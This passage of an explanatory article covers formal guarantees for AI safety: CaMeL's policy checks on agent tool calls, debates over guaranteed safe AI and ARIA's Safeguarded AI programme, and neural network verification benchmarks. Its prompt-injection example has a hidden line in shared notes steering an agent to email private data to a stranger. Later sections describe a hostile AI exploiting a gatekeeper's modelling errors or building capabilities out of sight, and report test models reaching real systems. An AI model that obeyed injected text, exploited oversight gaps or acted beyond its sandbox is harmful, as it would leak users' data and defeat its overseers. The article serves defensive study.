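CaMeL, a design from 2025, doesn't try to make the model better at this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper on using it in companies, explains that it treats the model as a black box and checks each use of a tool. For the meeting notes, it could work like this:

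1. The model turns your request into a short program that finds the notes, looks up Bob's address and sends the email.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its origin. Bob's address comes from your contacts, and the text of the notes comes from a shared file.
3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might say that an address taken from a shared file can't receive your documents.

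No matter how persuasive the hidden line is, the interpreter refuses to send the email if the model adds the stranger's address. An ordinary sandbox gives weaker protection, because once it allows the agent to send email, an injected instruction can make the agent put private data in a message that looks normal. Filters that search for suspicious phrases can miss an attack with new wording.

The guarantee is that each of the agent's tool calls obeys the policy. It assumes that the labels are correct, that the interpreter has no bugs and that the agent can act only through tool calls. The interpreter can check each call without a model of what happens after the email arrives.

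This is hard to prove because CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features such as Python's error handling prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, a plan might stop with an error if a private file contains the word "merger" and otherwise send a greeting. The greeting contains nothing private, but anyone who receives it learns that the word isn't in the file. The paper suggests replacing Python with a small special-purpose language that has only simple conditions and loops with a fixed limit.

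Strict rules also make an agent less useful. If you ask it to "do whatever Bob's email asks", the right actions depend on text that the policy marks as untrusted. The interpreter can block the task or require your approval for each step. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading the requests, and the rule then protects them much less than it seems to.

Much of what people want from an assistant can't be written as a rule about tools and data. If the agent sends Bob a misleading summary of the meeting, it hasn't broken a rule about who may receive which data. A policy can limit a payment to approved suppliers and a maximum amount, but it can't check whether the purchase is a good idea. Actions that are each permitted can also do harm together, such as filling every free hour in a colleague's calendar, unless someone anticipated that case and wrote a rule against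 it.

The rules also fail if the boundary they rely on isn't there. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real systems. The tests relied on the false assumption that the models could affect only what was inside the test environment. Anthropic hadn't claimed a formal proof that the tests were isolated, so the incident didn't refute one. But a proof about the models' permitted actions that started from the same assumption would still have been valid, and it would not have kept the models out of those systems.

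## The dispute over world models and the change of course at ARIA

A gatekeeper's proof covers only the world its model describes. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the situations people worry about most, such as an AI helping someone make a virus. ARIA, the British agency that had backed the idea with £59 million, changed its plans during this argument, though mostly for other reasons.

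### Guarantees and estimates

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs can establish facts about symbols, such as the text of a program, but not about machines in the physical world. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would work, or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

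About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, preventing every software failure would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson pointed out that when engineers calculate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail, they call the result an estimate. He understood the proponents of guaranteed safe AI to be promising a failure rate of zero, and said that no engineered system in the physical world has such a guarantee.

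Most of them didn't promise quite this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the position paper he was criticising, calls for a quantitative guarantee, and Dalrymple's sample specification allowed a chance of harm of up to 1 in 10,000. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they wrote that breaking a provable contract would be physically impossible.

But his distinction still matters for the more modest version, since the 1 in 10,000 figure holds only inside the model. The framework's answer is that the bound can include the chance that the model is wrong, as the earlier formula does with ε. The guarantee then contains an estimate, and the dispute is over how small that estimate can be and how anyone would know.

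*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) defends the paper partly on the grounds that every safety method rests on assumptions. A company that tests a chatbot and then releases it assumes that the public's requests will resemble the tests, and that being tested didn't make the chatbot behave better. With a world model, the assumptions are written down, so other people can challenge them. This is an advantage, but a written assumption can still be false. A proof based on a poor model could even lead people to stop watching a system they would otherwise have supervised closely.

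Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also criticized papers that claim too much, although he likes formal verification and wants it used as one method among several. Steve Omohundro replied that critics had the argument backwards. He was claiming that powerful AI makes it dangerous to do without proofs, not that proofs make safety easy. Tests can limit the probability of an error if later use resembles the tests, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs that nobody tested.

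This is a good reason to want proofs, but it isn't evidence that they are available.

### Bridges and hostile designers

Omohundro also answered Dickson's claim that guarantees about physical things could only be rough and short-lived. The world has about five million bridges, and they fail so rarely that a collapse makes the news. Engineers have design rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of where their equations stop working. He proposed writing those rules in Lean so that an AI could design a bridge and attach a proof that the design follows them.

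Another participant objected that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but that a designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still has a fatal fault.

The same problem affects a gatekeeper. Suppose its model is wrong about one in every 10,000 plans it approves. If an AI picks one of a million approved plans without regard to the model's errors, the chance of a bad pick is 1 in 10,000. But the million plans include about 100 bad ones, and a hostile AI that can recognise one of them can pick it every time. Engineers therefore can't estimate ε from a record of ordinary use if the AI might be looking for the model's mistakes.

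Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practice wouldn't withstand such an opponent. He wanted proofs that cover everything a stated class of attackers could do. People can describe that class fairly well for software that an attacker can reach only through a network, but for a bridge, someone would have to list the ways of damaging it.

The discussion turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship will keep its power. Nobody could compute a model of the ship at the level of basic physics. In a circuit diagram, power supplies never fail, so a proof based on one would be easy but worthless. A useful model would need a level of detail somewhere between these two, and no theorem determines which level is right.

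Omohundro replied that proof can't prevent physical failures in general, but it can bound their probability, limit the damage and make records of a ship's parts and maintenance trustworthy. Trustworthy records are the most practical of these. They would make it harder to hide builders' mistakes and ignored manuals, which one reader suspected cause more accidents than bad designs do.

### Modelling bodies and people

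Biology is much harder to model than a ship. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone is to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which had two billion atoms.

A simulation also needs measurements to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks.

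Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers' models are grounded in them. Even if that is right, it doesn't help much with the calculation. People learn the details of how water freezes by measuring it rather than by calculating from the equations for elementary particles, and they would have to do the same for most of what happens in a body.

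The framework has a better answer, which is that a model doesn't need to predict everything. It can allow people to do anything within a stated set, and the proof then has to hold for every action in that set. The model of the hospital tank already treated water use this way, without explaining why people use water.

This works if the set is wide enough to include what people actually do and narrow enough for the controller to cope with all of it. For some risks, no such set may exist. Dickson's example was a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. A reader could post an answer online, email it to a stranger or put it in a political speech. If the model has no limits on what readers might believe or do, every answer could lead to harm, and the gatekeeper has to block them all. If it has limits, someone has to justify them with evidence about how people respond to what they read,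 and Dickson argued that nobody has a precise model of that.

A similar difficulty arises with software alone. A program can come with a proof that attackers can't make it misbehave. Proving that the program will never damage anyone else's computer is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a distant database. The checker would need the code of that database and of everything else the program could reach.

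Dickson also doubted that better AI would remove these obstacles before it was too late. Omohundro's optimism about the mathematics has held up well. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and models have since produced proofs of famous open problems. But progress in finding proofs is weak evidence about how well AI will be able to measure a brain or learn how a virus behaves.

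### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

Both sides discussed the DNA synthesiser, a machine that receives a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and builds the matching molecule. Dickson noted that nobody has a formal guarantee that today's synthesisers can't make smallpox.

Dickson took the proponents to want a proof that any given sequence was unlikely to do harm. A critic of his post said he had ignored a narrower proposal, for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Omohundro later said he had in mind a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant a system that works out which sequences are safe. Dickson's reading was understandable, though, since their own virus example had called for a proof of safety for humans.

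The three rules need very different proofs.

| Rule for the machine | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The control software never starts a job unless the order exactly matches an entry | Everything on the list is harmless, alone and in combination |
| Refuse any order that contains a listed pathogen sequence | The control software rejects every order with a match | Every dangerous order contains a listed sequence |
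| Refuse any order whose chance of harming people is above a limit | Nothing useful today | A model that predicts harm from a sequence is accurate |

With an approved list A, the property is

`the machine starts making s → s is in A`

for every possible order s. This is a claim about comparing two pieces of text. Engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, so the proof itself is well within reach, and it needs no model of a cell.

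The list of pathogens needs a proof of about the same difficulty but a much stronger assumption, that the list covers every dangerous sequence. No simple list does, even if the software enforces it perfectly, because different sequences can encode the same protein and nobody can list a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

An approved list avoids that problem by excluding every unfamiliar sequence. But researchers often want a sequence because nobody has made it before, and they would have to wait for the board to approve it. The board would have to judge the new sequence with the same incomplete knowledge of biology that makes the third rule fail. If it approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it.

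Other assumptions concern the machine. Its chemistry sometimes adds a wrong letter, so the molecule may differ from the one ordered. Someone could replace the controller with one that checks nothing. Omohundro accepted that protection against physical tampering would need a model of the device and proofs that go beyond common practice.

The proof also covers only the machines that have the lock, and an attacker could look for an older machine without it. A reader raised the more general worry that a hostile AI might build what it needs out of sight. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge, and he thought the years before safe infrastructure was in place would be the most dangerous.

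Dickson's argument therefore succeeds against a machine that has to calculate harm, but not against the approved list. But the list is useful because it means the theorem doesn't have to include biology, so the public's safety would depend mainly on the people who write the list.

### ARIA's original plan

In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple suggested that scientific world models combined with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme followed in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director.

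The plan had a political aim as well as a technical one. According to the programme's revised thesis, ARIA had wanted to show frontier AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA divided the work into three parts:

- **Tools.** Researchers would create languages for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. ARIA's list of theory projects had 22 entries in August 2026, of which 15 were still active. One of them studies supermartingales, the danger scores described earlier.
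- **Machine learning.** One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to develop AI that could use the tools. ARIA wanted it to have strong security and a diverse board that would keep its decisions in the interest of humanity.
- **Applications.** Teams would try the method on real problems. In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were to work on quantitative safety guarantees, and Oxford researchers led two of the projects.

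### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. He had already told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA later moved the money to the tools.

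ARIA then dropped the second round of physical applications, though the existing teams could finish their work. The reason given on its programme page concerns other people's AI more than the method. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the hope that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this hope had proved wrong. A gatekeeper offers less protection once people can get a dangerous system that doesn't use one.

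Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware designs and models.

ARIA's reasons were that AI had advanced faster than it expected and that international agreement looked harder to reach. Neither reason shows that world models don't work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had won it, and the second round of applications before inviting proposals, so no large trial of a gatekeeper had taken place. Supporters therefore can't cite a success either, and Dalrymple's hope of outperforming existing operations in at least one field remains untested.

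The plan still includes world models. Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, including systems that follow the Simplex design, as the tools improve. She is more cautious about climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain. There she thinks the goal may have to change from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent. That is much weaker than a guarantee about outcomes, and these are the fields where Dickson's objections are strongest.

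### Cybersecurity first

In cybersecurity, much of what engineers need to describe is already made of symbols. ARIA's call for proposals, published on 20 May 2026, limits its claims to attacks made by "sending bits through wires". It argues that such attacks succeed by making code behave in ways its designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out every unintended behaviour would prevent them. DARPA's work on the quadcopter and helicopter had already shown that verified code could withstand professional attackers.

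The restriction excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, tricking employees or physically eavesdropping on a chip. ARIA cites an estimate that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

Some of the modelling problem also arises with the processor. Manufacturers usually describe what a processor does in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and people discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently. Before anyone can prove how a program behaves on such a chip, someone has to turn that prose into a mathematical model and check that the hardware matches the model.

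ARIA acknowledges that the specifications and assumptions behind such proofs may have gaps, so its £20 million call pays for attackers as well as builders. Teams work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a "Blue Team" builds a piece of software and proves its main security properties.
2. For one week, an independent "Red Team", which has been able to watch the whole process, tries to break it.
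3. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and chooses its next target.

A successful attack reveals a gap in the specification, the assumptions or the checker. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's funding page was still inviting more Blue Teams in November. If the first projects began on 1 September as planned, their first cycle ended in late October. ARIA's October account of the projects describes their goals but reports no results.

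As part of the earlier work on physical systems, a team studying medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified places where a guaranteed AI might be useful. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves the cybersecurity teams about a year to produce software that the Red Team can't break.

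## Proving that a network's answer is stable near one input

A gatekeeper or a verified firewall can limit what an AI does without any proof about the network inside it. Some researchers instead try to prove properties of the network itself. Its weights are fixed after training, and a single pass through it is a finite calculation, so a statement about its inputs and outputs can be as precise as one about the pump program. The difficulty is finding a precise statement that is worth proving.

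### A property that doesn't mention cats

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and other classes, and a person has labelled one photograph "cat". If each pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker, the picture still shows a cat, so the network's answer shouldn't change. An engineer can state this requirement with only the photograph, its label and a limit on the size of the change. "The network recognises every cat" can't serve as a specification, because nobody can define a cat in pixels, any more than they can define a pedestrian.

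Local robustness is the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Let x be the photograph, written as a list of numbers, and let c be its correct class. The network gives each class j a score fⱼ(x) and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is robust at x with radius ε if

`f_c(x′) − fⱼ(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i`

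The allowed inputs x′ form a box centred on x. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by at most two steps, which people rarely notice.

Trained networks often lack this stability. A search can usually find a tiny change to an image that makes an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A search that finds none doesn't show that none exists, and there are too many possible images to test them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can take five settings, there are about 10^2147 images to test.

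Local robustness became the standard property to verify partly because a single network and a set of labelled images provide hundreds of problems for testing a verification tool. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, also notes that many suitable networks are publicly available and that most other verification tasks can be translated into questions about local robustness.

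### One network by hand

Many of these networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The first step of the pump program is the same operation.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs. Its score for "cat" is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and its score for "dog" is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin between them is

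`y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)`

At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so y = 1 and the answer is "cat". The claim to prove is that y stays above 0 when each input changes by up to 0.3 in either direction, so that x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8.

The cheapest method, interval propagation, tracks the range of each quantity:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
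2. The first ReLU leaves its range unchanged. The second turns negative values into 0, so its output lies between 0 and 1.1.
3. The margin y is therefore at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

This lower limit is true but too weak to prove the claim. It combines the lowest first score, which occurs at x₁ = 0.7, with the highest second score, which occurs at x₁ = 1.3, and x₁ can't be both at once. The range-tracking tool in the first section also didn't record how two quantities were related, which is why it couldn't prove that y − y is 0.

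Splitting the problem into two cases keeps that relation:

- If x₁ − x₂ is 0 or more, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. Then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

Every input in the box falls into one of the two cases, so y is always at least 0.4 and the answer is always "cat".

A third method, linear relaxation, lies between these two in cost and precision. It replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. When z runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the line joining the two ends of the graph gives

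`ReLU(z) ≤ (11/12) · (z + 0.1)`

If z = x₁ − x₂, replacing the second ReLU with z gives a lower bound on y that is a linear combination of x₁ and x₂. The bound's smallest value in the box is 0.35, at (0.7, 0.2), which is enough to prove the claim without splitting into cases.

The straight line fits worse over a wider range. The table gives each method's lower limit on y for the original radius and a larger one.

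| Method | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Splitting into two cases | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At a radius of 0.45 only splitting proves the claim. At 0.6 the claim is false because x₂ can now fall to −0.1 in the case where y = 2x₂. The input (1, −0.1) gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and "dog" a score of 1.1.

### Bounds, branches and completeness

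Most leading verifiers combine these methods in a procedure called branch and bound. A verifier first computes quick bounds for the whole box and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new bounds for each. It discards any case where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. It can also test particular inputs along the way, and it stops if it finds one that violates the property.

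Only ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative need splitting. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always at least 0.9, so the first ReLU doesn't need splitting. Each ReLU that does can double the number of cases, so 40 of them could produce about a trillion. Good bounds help limit this growth by letting the verifier discard a case before splitting it further.

Interval propagation and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete when used alone, because a negative lower limit doesn't show whether the property holds. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, only linear expressions remain, and it can find their lowest value exactly. Given enough time, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample. In practice users set a time limit, so even a complete verifier often returns no answer.

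### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Early tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting every ReLU in such a network would produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first the values of these variables don't have to match the ReLU function, and Reluplex then corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. Many ReLUs turned out not to matter to the search, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

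Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose inputs a and b must each be 0 or 1, standing for false and true, and the puzzle requires at least one of them to be true but not both. The network

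`ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1)`

outputs 0 exactly when a and b solve the puzzle. Further ReLUs can check that each input really is 0 or 1. Proving that such a network never outputs 0 amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, and puzzles with many variables can be extremely hard.

This limit is milder than the one set by Rice's theorem, because a complete procedure exists for ReLU networks. The procedure may take far too long on some networks, but it is manageable on others, such as the 300-ReLU networks.

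Those networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises the drone either to turn or that it is "clear of conflict" and can keep its course. Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks, including two that are easy to put into words:

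- If the intruder is far enough away, the network always advises "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is close and on a collision course, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

These properties cover large regions of possible encounters, whereas local robustness covers the area around one input. Engineers could write them because each of the five numbers in an input, unlike a single pixel value, has a plain meaning, such as a speed or an angle. Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness for some inputs.

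None of this proves that the aircraft stay apart. A network that advised turning towards a nearby intruder would satisfy both properties, because "turn" isn't "clear of conflict". Even good advice can fail if a sensor misreports the intruder's course, the drone turns too slowly or the intruder turns the same way. Proving separation would require a model of how both aircraft move and a proof covering a whole sequence of advice, like the closed-loop proofs for cars and spacecraft described earlier.

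### What the tools could settle in 2025

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

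The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy benchmark. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 cases, each within 116 seconds. They found that the networks violated the property being checked in 47 cases and satisfied it in the other 139.

α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois, won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. The best tools now work in much the same way, using linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors.

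α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular cases, or about 95%. That overall figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the cases concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table includes two benchmarks from the extended track, the vision transformers and VGG16.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
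| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100, images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A settled case can be either a proof or a counterexample. Of the 129 CIFAR-100 cases that α,β-CROWN settled, 100 were proofs and 29 were counterexamples. These percentages also don't apply to randomly chosen images, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks and removed cases that a simpler method could already prove.

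VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 cases allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. If only a few inputs vary, most ReLUs may keep the same sign throughout the box, leaving the verifier little to split. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of undecided ReLUs as well as the size of the network.

A competition ranking can also hide differences between tools. König ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 small image classifiers, using a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. The tests included 2,500 cases with ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At least one of three verifiers that use graphics processors settled 2,364 of these cases, but only 1,048 were settled by all three. A user who gets no answer from one tool may therefore get one from another.

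The organisers scheduled the next competition for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 figures may understate what tools can do now.

### Who checks the verifier?

A counterexample is a certificate, since anyone can run the network on that input and check the answer. The competition didn't require a certificate for a proof, so a user who reads "the property holds" has to trust the whole verifier. Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers in 2025 were wrong.

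To check whether verifiers report false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of 50 cases, each with a counterexample that standard searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT reported false proofs in 12 of these cases and CORA in 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team designed the benchmark.

The tools NNV and α,β-CROWN also gave conflicting results on the 200 CIFAR-100 cases. NNV reported proofs for 190 and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 cases had both a "proof" and a "counterexample". NNV includes one method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain the conflict.

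Rounding made these disagreements harder to judge. The organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They published two sets of scores, one under a strict rule that a counterexample had to work exactly on their machine, and one under a rule that allowed an error of one millionth. NNV came first on CIFAR-100 under the strict rule. Under the other, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell to zero.

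A proof of local robustness shows that a network with particular weights gives the same answer for every input in one box. It assumes that the label is right, that the deployed network uses those same weights and that rounding doesn't matter. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. That would reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted, as Lean's small kernel does for mathematics.

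### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Ordinary training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures its errors on the training examples. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the loss across the whole box around each example. In an early version, which computes this limit by interval propagation, training minimises

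`κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × interval limit on the worst loss`

Here κ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the network learns the task first and then becomes easier to verify.

Training of this kind can make the tiny network easier to verify but less accurate. Interval propagation gave a lower limit of −0.2 for the cat's margin. If training multiplies the second ReLU's input by 0.8, the "dog" score is at most 0.88 in the box, and the lower limit rises to 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02, so intervals alone prove the claim. But at (1, −0.1), where the original network answered "dog", the scores are now 0.9 for "cat" and 0.88 for "dog". The network therefore answers "cat", which is wrong if that input really was a dog.

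Researchers measure this trade-off with two numbers. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP had some of the best published results when De Palma and colleagues introduced it in 2024. At a radius of 2/255, they reported an ordinary accuracy of about 80% and a certified accuracy of about 63%. At 8/255, the figures were about 53% and 35%. Networks trained without regard to provability classify well over 95% of these images correctly.

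In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) checked how much of the reported progress was real. Each method has many settings, and earlier researchers had usually published results for one combination that compared well with rival methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos gave each of four methods 300 training runs per benchmark and looked for the best trade-offs between the two kinds of accuracy.

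The newer methods did better at 2/255 than any previously reported. SABR, for example, improved on earlier results by more than one percentage point in both ordinary and certified accuracy. It searches for a harmful input and applies interval propagation only to a smaller box around it. This no longer gives a sound limit during training, so a verifier has to supply the proof afterwards. MTL-IBP also searches for a harmful input, but it minimises a weighted mix of the loss at that input and the interval limit for the whole box.

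Researchers found little progress in certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 since the first interval-based methods. Those methods, when properly tuned, still gave some of the best trade-offs. The researchers conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled.

The published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose a method's settings by looking at its results on the test images. Kaulen and his co-authors did the same so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images, the resulting trade-offs were always worse.

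The final checks are slow even for these small networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged, which suggests that the extra time settled few more cases.

### The distance to language models

Language models are transformers, and the largest vision transformer in the table has 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many. Even VGG16, with 138 million, has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its current leading models.

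The transformers in the competition were also simplified. They had two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These transformers classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 cases undecided at a radius of 1/255. Transformers are harder to verify partly because they multiply varying quantities together, so fixing the sign of every ReLU's input doesn't reduce the problem to linear expressions.

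Text also needs a different definition of a small change. Adding 1/255 to a word has no meaning, and replacing a single word can reverse what a sentence says. safeNLP used an existing language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It generated many rewordings of the sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. A much smaller network then classified each list, for example deciding whether a user was asking if they were talking to a robot. The verifier had to show that this small network gave the same answer throughout the box.

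α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample might not correspond to any real sentence, because it is only a point in the box. A proof, on the other hand, doesn't cover a new rewording whose list falls outside the box. And in both cases, the verifier examined only the small network with 4,000 parameters and took the language model's numbers as given.

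## Statistical certificates and what robustness proofs leave out

The verifiers in the last section follow the arithmetic through every layer of a network, so they are hard to use on large networks. In randomised smoothing, engineers instead run the network on many noisy copies of an input, count the answers, and calculate from the counts how far the input could move without changing the most common answer.

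### A vote among noisy copies

Earlier researchers had proposed the technique with looser guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee that the vote shares alone can support. For a photograph, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and run the network on the result.
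2. Repeat this many times with fresh noise and count the answers. The smoothed classifier's answer is whichever class the network would give most often.
3. From the count, calculate p_A, a lower limit on the chance of the winning class, and p_B, an upper limit on the chance of any other class.
4. Calculate the radius R.

`R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))`

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every photograph less than R away. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each of which ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

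Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker limited to that distance could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by a single step each would exceed the limit, because it amounts to a distance of about 1.5.

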